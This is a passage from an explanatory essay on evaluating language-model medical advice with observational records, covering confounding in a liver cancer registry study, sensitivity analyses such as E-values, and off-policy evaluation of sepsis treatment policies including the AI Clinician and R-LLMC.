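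A language model could also fill gaps from its general knowledge. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, small sets of example patients and asked them to classify new ones. With fewer than 50 examples, the models did better on average than conventional machine learning. However, only one of the three tasks, predicting deaths from sepsis, involved predicting a later outcome, and none compared treatments. Using a language model this way would also weaken the check, because it may make the same mistakes as the model that gave the advice.

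The remaining option is to abstain. Callahan and colleagues required at least 100 patients when they compared databases, and they rejected comparisons in which the two groups' propensity scores did not overlap. Analysts can instead drop the patients without overlap and report a result for the rest, but that result doesn't help if the current patient resembles the ones they dropped. The lack of an answer matters most for rare diseases and new treatments, where doctors have the least other evidence. The doctor should learn the reason for abstaining, because it determines what to try next. If there are too few cases, another hospital may have more. If every similar patient received the same treatment because of a rule, the doctor needs data from a hospital with a different rule, or from a trial.

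## When the records are biased

More cases make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct bias in how doctors chose treatments or how hospitals recorded the results. The liver cancer study mentioned at the beginning had 13,614 patients but still cannot show whether language models gave good advice.

Yang and colleagues used a Korean national registry of patients diagnosed between 2008 and 2020. In March 2025 they gave three models (ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5) each patient's recorded details and the guidelines in force at diagnosis, and asked for the single best treatment. Two liver specialists then judged whether each recommendation matched the treatment the patient had received. ChatGPT 4o matched in 31% of cases, Gemini 2.0 in 33% and Claude 3.5 in 27%. The models' advice came years after the treatment decisions, so it could not have influenced them.

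The table compares patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT 4o's advice with patients whose treatment did not. A hazard ratio below 1 means the matched patients died at a lower rate.

| Method | Early disease | Advanced disease |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.626 | 2.271 |
| Regression on recorded characteristics | 0.743 | 1.650 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.847 | 1.513 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.789 | 1.571 |

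Matched patients lived longer than unmatched patients if their disease was early, but died sooner if it was advanced. The pattern was the same but somewhat weaker for the other two models. With all stages combined and no adjustment, the ratio for ChatGPT 4o was 0.946, so the advice would have looked mildly reassuring in a check that ignored stage.

### Bad advice or missing facts

The result for advanced disease could mean that the model gave harmful advice. ChatGPT 4o recommended supportive care, which relieves symptoms without treating the cancer, for 436 patients with advanced cancer. Their doctors instead used chemoembolisation, which delivers chemotherapy into a tumour and blocks its blood supply. If the procedure gave some of those patients extra months of life, they would have lost those months by following the model's advice.

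It could also mean that the doctors knew things the registry does not contain. The registry gives the size and number of tumours, but not where in the liver they were, how close they lay to major blood vessels, or whether a procedure was technically feasible. It also leaves out patients' wishes. Suppose two patients look identical in the registry and the model recommends supportive care for both. One patient's scan shows that chemoembolisation is possible, so the doctor performs it, against the model's recommendation. The other patient's scan rules it out, so the doctor gives supportive care, as the model recommended. The second patient will probably die sooner, even if the doctor made the right choice both times.

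The recorded differences between the groups fit this explanation. Among patients with advanced disease, the cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62.4% of those whose treatment matched ChatGPT 4o's advice and 23.7% of those whose treatment did not, and the matched patients also had worse liver function. Among patients with early disease, the unmatched patients were older and had worse liver function. In early disease, the models tended to recommend ambitious treatments that only fairly fit patients can have, and in advanced disease, gentler treatments that doctors often reserve for frail patients. Patients' fitness could therefore explain both results. The quality of the advice could explain them only if the models were good at early disease and bad at advanced disease, which is possible because advanced disease is more complicated.

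Yang and colleagues also compared patients who had received the same treatment. Those whose treatment matched the model's advice did not consistently live longer than was typical for that treatment. Among patients with advanced disease who received supportive care, for example, those for whom the model had recommended it had similar or shorter survival. Treatment can't explain shorter survival among patients who all had the same kind of treatment, so the model was probably recommending supportive care for the sickest of them.

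Sicker patients and some bad advice from the models could both have contributed to the result. The study's design makes the two hard to separate because it groups patients by whether their treatment matched the model's recommendation, so the unmatched group mixes people who received more than the model advised with people who received less. For example, ChatGPT 4o recommended sorafenib, a cancer drug, for 670 patients with advanced disease who got only supportive care. A historical check would test something narrower, such as whether patients for whom the model recommends supportive care live longer with chemoembolisation.

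### What adjustment leaves behind

Adjustment moved both results towards 1. On a logarithmic scale, regression removed 37% of the association in early disease and 39% in advanced disease, while weighting removed 65% and 50%. These percentages reflect only the recorded factors. After weighting, the groups were well balanced on every recorded characteristic, but they may still have differed in what the doctors saw on the scans. Unrecorded factors could account for anywhere from none to all of the remaining association.

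Comparisons with trials suggest that adjusting cancer registry data often leaves much of the bias in place. *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Kumar, Guss and colleagues, 2020) compared treatments' effects on survival in 141 randomised trials with their effects among similar patients in a US registry. Without adjustment, the registry's hazard ratio fell inside the trial's 95% interval for 56% of the trials. Weighting by propensity scores raised this to 64%, and regression to 70%. Adjustment raised the correlation between the registry's effects and the trials' from 0.17 to only about 0.26, far below the 0.82 in RCT-DUPLICATE.

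Adjustment corrected most of the worst errors. For ten of the 49 trials that found a survival benefit, the unadjusted registry analysis significantly favoured the wrong treatment, and regression reduced that number to one. But for 57 of the 92 trials that found no significant difference, the registry analysis still showed a significant difference after regression. Some of those differences may be real but too small for the trials to detect, because the median trial had only 396 patients and the median registry analysis had 6,543.

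The US registry had no laboratory results and no ratings of how well patients coped with daily life. The Korean registry had both, so adjustment may have worked better there, but nobody can tell how much better without a trial of the same question.

The registry also had gaps that adjustment could not fix. Yang and colleagues excluded 6,160 of 19,774 patients (31%), mostly because laboratory results were missing (2,842) or follow-up was too short (2,640). If doctors skipped blood tests for people who were plainly dying, the exclusions removed some of the sickest patients. Suppose half of the remaining patients died within three years. The death rate among all 19,774 could then be anywhere from 34%, if every excluded patient survived, to 66%, if none did.

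### Good care can hide a danger

High-risk patients can look safe in the records because doctors gave them more intensive care. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One program learned from the records that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their risk below the average. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says the project's doctors thought this was probably what happened. The doctors added that people with asthma may notice breathing trouble earlier and get to a doctor sooner.

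Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they receive intensive care and 20% die if they don't, and 95% of them receive it. Their recorded death rate is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%,

about half the 10.9% that Caruana and colleagues report for all 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets. If a language model recommended sending an asthma patient home, a check that looked only at how such patients usually fared would approve. A check that compared home with hospital treatment would find very few asthma patients who had gone home, and would have good reason to abstain.

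The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients, even though these were the project's most accurate models. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they were more worried about similar errors they couldn't see, for example in pregnant women, who may also receive more intensive care. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model whose parts people can inspect, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and they suspect that more intensive care is the cause here too.

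The researchers asked the doctors about the asthma rule because the rule surprised them. A similar mistake about a less familiar illness might go unnoticed.

### Outcomes that are missing or misleading

Some records contain outcomes for only one of two possible decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working with a company that wanted a program to help decide on small loans. The company knew whether applicants repaid only if its loan officers had approved them. It could therefore check whether the program was right to reject someone the officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve someone they had turned down, because that person never received a loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Hospitals have the same gap when they hold test results only for patients whom doctors chose to test.

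In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in a Wisconsin court, where a judge either imposed cash bail or released people without payment. When the judge imposed bail, nobody could learn what the person would have done without it. The researchers randomized whether the judge saw a computed risk score, so they could compare the judge's decisions with and without it. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the decisions. For a program deciding alone, the researchers could calculate only a range of possible error rates, but they concluded that the risk score and a language model would each have classified people less accurately than the judge.

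A recorded outcome may also be a substitute for the one that matters. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations, mentions the use of health care costs to estimate how much care people need. Someone who cannot get to a clinic has low costs no matter how ill they are. If a check used cost as its outcome, a treatment might even score well because it left patients too weak to come back.

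Collecting more information about each patient can make this worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common view that extra data can only improve a risk estimate or leave it unchanged. If a program that predicts cost is also given each patient's distance from the clinic, it will predict cost more accurately but rate distant patients as healthier than they are.

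Hospitals also record some patients less fully than others. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had no usable heart rate, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. Patients who lacked a common kidney test had a slightly lower predicted risk of death, probably because doctors did not order the test for people who looked well. In an overwhelmed emergency department, a missing result could instead indicate a higher risk.

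Gaps in recorded outcomes can create false differences between groups. Suppose a treatment harms 10% of patients in each of two districts, but doctors record 90% of the harms in one district and 50% in the other. The treatment will appear to harm 9% of patients in the first district and 5% in the second. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that observational records alone cannot show whether such a difference is real.

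Unrecorded harms distort a comparison of two treatments less when both are used within one district. If the true rates of harm are 10% and 20% and doctors record half of the harms from each treatment, the recorded rates are 5% and 10%. The ratio is still right, although the difference is half its true size. But if patients on one treatment come back for more check-ups, doctors will find a larger share of its harms, and the ratio will be wrong too.

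Accurate records can also be out of date. The Korean data end in 2020, and Yang and colleagues note that they do not cover immunotherapy, newer drug combinations or a form of radiation delivered through the liver's arteries. The results were similar in three periods between 2008 and 2020, so changes within those years probably did not produce the pattern. But a check based on the registry could precisely compare sorafenib with chemoembolisation when a doctor today might be choosing between two treatments that hardly anyone in the registry received.

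### Rejected actions leave no new evidence

A check can also bias the records it will use later. If doctors follow its advice, they stop taking the actions it rejects, and the case base gains no new evidence about those actions.

Suppose a new treatment works for 70% of patients and the usual one for 60%. There is a 16% chance that the new treatment will work for at most two of its first five patients. If it worked for two, a check that took this as a 40% success rate would reject the treatment. If doctors then stopped using it, the record would stay at two out of five. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because a poor treatment with a lucky start remains in use and its failures accumulate.

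Waiting for more cases would prevent that error, but it doesn't help if the early cases are confounded. If doctors first tried the treatment on their sickest patients, a check might reject it even after several hundred cases, and the healthier patients whose results could have shown its value would never receive it.

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, treats the decision to accept a case as partly an investment in knowledge. Slides on the work from IBM Research (2021) set out the aim as maximising

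E[ Σ γᵗ aₜ (yₜ − c) ],

where t numbers the cases in order, aₜ is 1 if the decision-maker accepts case t and 0 otherwise, yₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, c is the cost of accepting, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later cases less weight. In the simplest version, in which all cases look alike, Wei shows that the best policy is to accept whenever the estimated value is above a threshold, and that the threshold becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. Early on, it is worth accepting some cases that look slightly unprofitable, because their outcomes improve every later decision.

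A lender can accept that trade-off, but a hospital that did so would be giving some patients a treatment that currently looks worse so that later patients benefit. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care just to obtain less biased data. A randomised trial is easier to justify when doctors are unsure which treatment is better, so when the records show only a small difference between treatments, a hospital could run a trial instead of relying on that difference.

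Hospitals that do not use the check are another source of evidence, while any remain. Cases where doctors overruled the check are less useful than they seem, because those doctors presumably saw something unusual about the patient. It is unclear how often real hospitals get stuck in this loop.

### Measuring how fragile a result is

Analysts can sometimes detect the effects of a factor that nobody recorded, or work out how strong it would have to be to change their conclusions, even though they cannot measure it.

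#### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a good one. If the control is an outcome, the treatment must not affect it, and it must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. An association between the treatment and the control outcome is then a sign of bias.

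*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* gives an example in which older people who had the flu vaccine went to hospital less often during flu season, which looked like a benefit of the vaccine. But the association was almost the same before the season began, when there was little flu to prevent, so at least part of the apparent benefit must have come from healthier people choosing to be vaccinated. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a similar test for COVID-19 vaccines, which uses infections in the first ten days after injection, before the vaccine could have worked.

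For the liver study, a possible control is the number of hospital admissions in the year before diagnosis, which cancer treatment cannot have affected. If matched patients with advanced disease had more of these admissions even after adjustment, they were probably frailer in ways the registry does not capture.

A negative control that detects no bias is weaker evidence than one that does. Bots and colleagues warn that a control may miss bias because there are too few cases, because two biases cancel out, or because the control does not capture an important confounder. Nobody can verify that a control shares the biases of the real comparison, and in a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% gave a reason to expect the biases to be the same.

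With dozens of negative controls, analysts can also estimate how large false effects typically are and widen their confidence intervals to match. The Stanford team's test on unrelated pairs of drugs and outcomes provides the kind of data needed for this. Wider intervals reduce false alarms, but they also make analysts miss more real effects, which is worse for a safety check if the missed effect is an increase in deaths.

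#### Bounds

When outcomes are missing, an analyst can calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose a language model would send home 700 of 1,000 emergency patients. Doctors sent 600 of those 700 home, and 12 came to harm. They admitted the other 100, so nobody knows how those patients would have done at home. If the hospital had followed the model, between 12 and 112 of the 700 (1.7% to 16%) would have come to harm.

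Collecting ten times as many records would not narrow that range. D'Amour shows that its width depends on the share of cases in which the model would accept and the human refused, here 100 in 1,000. The range is therefore wide when the model often disagrees with doctors, which is when a check is most useful. Randomly assigning cases to stricter and more lenient decision-makers can narrow it, because the lenient ones accept some cases that the stricter ones would refuse, and the outcomes of those cases are then recorded. An analyst could also assume that the 100 admitted patients were at most five times as likely to come to harm as those who went home. This lowers the upper limit to about 3%, but that limit is valid only if the assumption holds.

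#### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose a measure for unrecorded confounders called the E-value. It is the smallest risk ratio that such a factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond everything already adjusted for, to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) ),

and for a ratio below 1 the analyst first takes its inverse. A risk ratio of 1.65 gives an E-value of about 2.7.

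The 1.65 for advanced liver cancer is a hazard ratio, though, and hazard ratios exaggerate risk ratios when the outcome is common. Linden, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Conducting sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding in observational studies using E-values*, give an approximate conversion for outcomes that affect between 15% and 85% of people by the end of follow-up:

RR ≈ (1 − 0.5^√HR) / (1 − 0.5^√(1/HR)).

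The hazard ratio of 1.65 converts to a risk ratio of about 1.41, and the E-value falls to 2.2, or 2.0 for the confidence limit closest to 1. More than 85% of these patients may have died by the end of the study, which would make the conversion less reliable. The same calculation for early disease gives an E-value of only 1.8.

Whether 2.2 is reassuring depends on what the registry left out. VanderWeele and Ding suggest comparing an E-value with the strength of recorded factors. Spread beyond the liver was 2.6 times as common among the matched patients with advanced disease. To see what an unrecorded factor with the same imbalance could do, one can use the formula behind the E-value. The most by which a confounder can distort a risk ratio is

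B = (R₁ × R₂) / (R₁ + R₂ − 1),

where R₁ is the ratio between the factor and the treatment, and R₂ the ratio between the factor and the outcome. With R₁ at 2.6, R₂ would have to be about 1.9 for B to reach 1.41. So if "no local treatment is feasible" was 2.6 times as common among matched patients and roughly doubled their risk of death, it could account for the entire result. That seems quite plausible, and the 1.65 is therefore weak evidence that the model's advice was bad.

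Having many patients does not protect a result from this kind of doubt. VanderWeele and Ding cite a study in which breastfed children had a lower risk of leukaemia, with a risk ratio of 0.80. The association was highly statistically significant, but its E-value was only 1.8. In another study, babies fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as those fed only on breast milk. That gives an E-value of about 7.3, and few unrecorded factors are that strong.

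The E-value covers only confounding. It would not change if the 6,160 excluded patients differed from the rest, or if the registry had recorded the wrong treatments. VanderWeele and Ding deliberately set no threshold for a good E-value, so a software rule that accepted every result above 2, for example, would not come from them.

Researchers usually calculate E-values for effects they have found, but a safety check should also measure how easily confounding could hide a harm. Linden and colleagues explain that one can divide the observed risk ratio by any other value of interest and apply the same formula. Suppose a check shows no difference in deaths between the proposed treatment and its alternative, and the doctor wants to know whether the treatment could still raise deaths by 20%. The relevant ratio is 1.2, which has an E-value of 1.7. A fairly ordinary confounder could therefore have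 hidden this harm if doctors had mostly given the treatment to patients who were healthier in some unrecorded way.

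## Evaluating all of a model's recommendations from past records

A check on one recommendation compares two actions at one moment. But a hospital deciding whether to adopt a language model needs to know how its patients would fare if doctors followed the model's advice every time. Many treatments also involve a series of decisions. In sepsis, for example, doctors adjust fluids and vasopressors every few hours, and a patient's survival may depend more on the whole series than on any one dose.

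A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a for a patient in state s. Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have done under that policy, using records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. The aim is to find the policy's value,

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Sepsis studies often give no reward until the end of a patient's stay, then +1 for survival and −1 for death. (Some use +100 and −100.) Without discounting, a policy under which a share m of patients die has a value of 1 − 2m, so a 15% death rate gives +0.70.

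### Importance weighting

For a single decision, inverse probability weighting gives extra weight to patients who received an action that doctors seldom chose. Importance weighting extends this to a series by multiplying one ratio for each step:

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ), and V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ Rᵢ,

where μ is the estimated probability that doctors would choose the recorded action, and Rᵢ is patient i's total reward.

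If the policy recommends exactly one action in each situation, the numerator of each ratio is 1 when the doctor chose that action and 0 otherwise. A single mismatch therefore removes the patient from the calculation, even if every other decision agreed. If doctors would choose the model's action half the time at each of ten steps, about 1 patient in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would match the policy at every step, and that patient would be weighted as 1,024 people. In a group of 500 patients, there is a 61% chance that no patient would match at every step. Even with 90% agreement at each step, only 35% of patients would.

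Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which is called weighted importance sampling. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes but introduces some bias. It also doesn't make up for a lack of matching cases. If only three patients were treated as the policy recommends, the estimate is a weighted average of three outcomes.

The effective sample size measures how much evidence remains. It is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

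ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Equal weights give an ESS of n. If nine patients have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 91, the ESS is 10,000 / 8,290, or about 1.2, so the analysis has barely more information than the tenth patient provides.

The alternative is to train an outcome model that predicts how a patient would do if the policy took over from a given point. This uses every patient's record, but the predictions are guesses wherever doctors rarely did what the policy recommends. Doubly robust estimation adds a weighted correction to these predictions. We described it earlier for a single decision, and researchers have extended it to sequences of decisions.

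### The AI Clinician

The best-known use of these methods in medicine predates the common use of language models. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a program on records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital. They used reinforcement learning, in which software looks for the actions that lead to the highest total reward. The program sorted patients into 750 states and, every four hours, recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

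Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, chose the one with the best lower confidence limit on held-out patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to +100, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Without discounting, these values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. The conversion is rough, since 16.4% of the patients died in hospital, but it shows how large the claimed benefit was. They also noted that efforts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed.

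Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the published results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They wrote that this "does not pass the smell test" and attributed it to importance weighting, which ignores patients whose doctors acted differently from the policy. When a very sick patient dies despite intensive treatment, the death counts against the doctors but not against a policy that would have withheld the treatment.

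They also objected to the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same four hours, the summary may show a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor. The program could then learn to recommend vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that the no-drug score came from only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained their own result. They argued that a program that benefited from this bias would mostly have recommended no drugs, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They said the system was nowhere near ready for patients and called off-policy evaluation "a very difficult problem".

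Their reply shows that the AI Clinician did not get its score by recommending nothing, but not that the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice were as sick as everyone else. The team tried to reassure readers by noting that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. That helps somewhat when evaluating a single decision, but if only 5% of doctors agree at each step, just one patient in 400 gets the recommended action two steps in a row.

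Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, a group that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, described this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), a few months before the AI Clinician was published. They trained a similar sepsis policy on the same hospital's data and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. Those patients had stays of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, so the evaluation mostly concerned people who soon left intensive care or died. (Gottesman and colleagues call 25 the effective sample size, but by the formula above it would be at most 25.) Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

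The estimates were nearly useless because there were so few patients. The unweighted methods gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. One of the weighted methods ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all others, including the doctors' own.

Gottesman and colleagues also tested a simpler kind of evidence used in the AI Clinician paper. In that paper, death rates were lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones, and rose as the doses differed more. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their trained policy, for random doses and for no treatment. Sicker patients receive bigger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will produce this pattern. The pattern is therefore very weak evidence that the advice is good.

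The learned advice was also unstable. Regrouping the patients into 100 states from different random starting points produced policies that agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, so the advice a doctor received could have depended on which starting point was used.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) presents another sepsis system but does not use statistical off-policy evaluation, arguing that an obviously bad policy could score very well. Gottesman and colleagues are more hopeful. They advise researchers to examine the weights, to evaluate policies that resemble current practice, and to let a policy spread its probability over several reasonable actions. If a policy accepts any of three doses rather than only one, the evaluation can keep many patients it would otherwise discard.

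### R-LLMC, a language model with a separate judge

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* follows much of that advice. It describes R-LLMC, which recommends one of 25 vasopressor and fluid combinations every four hours:

1. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, reads 20 labelled measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers had trained it to imitate doctors' recorded choices. It can answer only with valid dose levels, so the software can calculate the exact probability of each combination.
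2. The software draws eight proposals from those probabilities. Some are duplicates, and on average 4.6 are different.
3. A separate value estimator, trained on whether past patients survived, scores each proposal twice. The software sets aside proposals whose two scores differ too much, unless that would leave none, and picks the highest-scoring one that remains.
4. Another language model writes an explanation. The choice is already final by then, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect the treatment.

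Importance weighting requires the probability of every possible recommendation, which a chatbot's free-text answer does not provide. Here a formula supplies it. Rank the actions from worst to best by the rule in step 3. Let F(a) be the chance that a single proposal ranks no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the chance that it ranks strictly lower. Then

π(a) = F(a)⁸ − F⁻(a)⁸.

If the top-ranked action has a 10% chance in each draw, for example, the system picks it with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

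The researchers trained the system on 4,043 patients and tested it on 500 others, of whom 15.2% died. They estimated each policy's value in two ways, once with a doubly robust estimator and once with an outcome model alone.

| Policy | Doubly robust value (95% interval) | Outcome model alone | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | +0.567 | 500 |
| R-LLMC | +0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | +0.685 | 1.9 |
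| R-LLMC without the disagreement rule | +1.022 (0.821 to 1.195) | +0.678 | not given |
| Imitation model, no selection | −0.108 (−0.367 to 1.411) | +0.583 | not given |
| Unaided language model | +0.181 (−0.281 to 1.013) | +0.308 | 2.1 |
| Random choice | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | +0.395 | 1.0 |

R-LLMC's advantage over the doctors was 0.214, with an interval from 0.091 to 0.300. On these figures, R-LLMC looks clearly better than the doctors, and the unaided model looks clearly worse than them.

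### Testing the scores

Some of the scores are impossible, because every patient's return lies between −1 and +1. Random choice scored −1.498, which is worse than if every patient had died immediately. The outcome model gave the same policy +0.395, a difference of 1.9 on a scale only 2 long. R-LLMC without its disagreement rule scored +1.022, which is better than if every patient had survived. The score of +0.881 is possible, but it comes from the same method as the impossible scores.

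The imitation model provides another test because a policy trained to copy doctors should score about as well as they do. The outcome model's estimate was close to the doctors' score, but the doubly robust estimate was −0.108, about 0.78 below it. Small differences from the doctors' estimated behaviour at each step had multiplied into very uneven weights.

R-LLMC's weights were just as uneven. Its effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. The doctors' effective sample size was 500 because comparing a policy with itself makes every ratio 1. The researchers limited each step's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, and this limit applied to 47% of R-LLMC's steps. Removing the limit barely changed the estimate (+0.877), but this is little reassurance because the estimate depends so heavily on a few patients. The narrow confidence interval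 is also little reassurance, because the researchers calculated it by resampling the same 500 patients while keeping the fitted models fixed. It therefore leaves out errors in those models and can't represent kinds of patients who were missing from the test group.

Converting the score into a death rate gives a sense of what it would mean. Gottesman and colleagues use an approximation that, with R-LLMC's discount of 0.99 per step, becomes

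V ≈ 0.99^(T − 1) × (1 − 2m),

where T is the average number of decisions per patient. The test patients averaged 9.6 decisions, so the first factor is about 0.92. For the doctors' actual death rate of 15.2%, the formula gives +0.64, reasonably close to the reported +0.667. For R-LLMC's +0.881, it gives a death rate of about 2%. Adjusting the formula to fit the doctors' score exactly raises this to 4%. Either way, different doses of two familiar treatments would have to prevent roughly three-quarters or more of the deaths, which is very hard to believe. The researchers themselves warn against reading the scores as changes in mortality.

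The outcome model's smaller estimate deserves more attention. It puts R-LLMC's advantage over the doctors at 0.118, a little over half of the +0.214. But it also estimates the doctors' own value at +0.567, about 0.10 below the estimate based on their patients' actual results. Its error on the only policy with known outcomes is almost as large as the advantage it finds for R-LLMC. Some of that error may cancel when the two policies are compared, but nobody can tell how much. The outcome model and R-LLMC's value estimator were also trained on the same patients' records, so if those records make a treatment look better than it is, both will overrate it.

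The gain, whatever it is worth, came from the selection step. When the researchers kept the same selection but replaced the language model with a small numerical network trained to imitate doctors, the doubly robust value was +0.880. The paper concludes that the language model's contribution is to make recommendations in a form that doctors can read and analysts can evaluate.

The unaided model's low score is also weak evidence about language models in general. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-14B, scored +0.665 without training on doctors' choices, almost the same as the doctors' score. Both models are small by current standards.

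The researchers then took the trained language model to an intensive care unit at Peking University Third Hospital, where 34% of the 571 patients died. They retrained the value estimator on local records and considered only five vasopressor levels. To avoid extreme weights, they also blended each policy with the local doctors' behaviour:

π_blend = μ + λ(π − μ),

where λ is between 0 and 1, and smaller values keep the blend closer to what doctors did.

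R-LLMC scored +0.387 and the doctors +0.330. The interval for the difference of +0.058 ran from −0.043 to +0.172, which is compatible with no benefit or a small loss. Random choice also scored +0.330 after the same blending, and an evaluation that cannot distinguish doctors from random choice has little power to detect bad advice. When the numerical network replaced the language model, selection slightly lowered the outcome model's estimate, from +0.240 to +0.216, so the gain from selection did not clearly carry over to that network.

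These two evaluations show the trade-off a hospital would face. In the first, the policy was free to differ from the doctors, but there was almost no direct evidence about its results. The second had more usable evidence, but it tested a blend of R-LLMC's recommendations and the doctors' decisions. A hospital that then followed R-LLMC's advice in full would be using a policy that the second evaluation had not tested.

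### Asking language models for the missing outcomes

Another approach is to fill in the outcomes that the records lack. An expert predicts what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment, and the analysis includes that prediction alongside the real cases. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) tests this in a sepsis simulator with 1,000 simulated patient histories at a time. In the ideal case, with correct predictions, the effective sample size was 994. Real experts are less accurate, and their time is expensive.

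Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, used language models instead. They studied hospital patients outside intensive care. Of these, 1,622 had received potassium through a drip and 1,187 had received concentrated salt solution. Each case involved one dosing decision, so there was no long sequence of decisions to match.

The researchers gave the language model the patient's details, a passage on which features matter most, and a dose that the patient had not received. The model predicted the potassium or sodium level three hours after the drip would have ended. A fixed formula turned the prediction into a reward, which was 1 for any level in the normal range and lower the further the level was outside it. The researchers then fitted an outcome model to the real and predicted cases together.

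To test the method, the researchers needed a policy whose true value they knew. They divided the patients into two groups, trained a policy to imitate the doctors' doses in one group, and estimated its value using the other group's records. They could then compare the estimate with the average reward the first group actually received. When they divided patients by sex, the doses were similar in both groups and the language models' predictions did little to improve the estimates. When they used patients on low doses to evaluate a high-dose policy, the predictions reduced the estimation error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium.

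The improvement levelled off after about 700 predictions for potassium and 500 for sodium. The averaged predictions of two language models were no better than those of the best single model. All five models in the study, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may predict more accurately.

This is good evidence that language models can help when records cover some doses poorly, but the task was much easier than judging a sepsis policy. The effect of a potassium drip is fairly predictable and a blood test measures it within hours. The reward also does little to penalise dangerous results. For a potassium level x above the normal maximum of 4.5, it is

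R(x) = exp[ −½ ((x − 4.5) / 2.5)² ].

A level of 6.5, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, still receives a reward of 0.73. Even an accurate estimate of a policy's average reward could therefore fail to show that the policy occasionally causes serious harm.

Mandyam and colleagues evaluated policies that imitated doctors. If a hospital used the same method to evaluate a language model's advice, it would risk circularity, because a model's mistaken belief about a treatment could influence both the recommendation and the prediction used to judge it. Imagine that a treatment works for 60% of patients, but the model's training has led it to predict 80%. It recommends the treatment often. If the records contain real outcomes for 10% of the cases and the model supplies the rest, the estimated success rate is

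0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80% = 78%.

More predictions would only bring the estimate closer to 80%. A second language model would help if it made different mistakes, but models trained on much of the same medical literature may make the same ones. *APRIL* does not test for this problem.

Its accuracy test can't rule the problem out either. The researchers could compare predictions with blood tests only for the doses patients had received, because no blood tests exist for other doses. A hospital could make the test more demanding by focusing on patients whose doctors made the unusual choice that the model recommends. There will be few such patients, but their outcomes are real, and their cases are the most likely to expose an error in the model.

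## Which errors the check catches and which it misses

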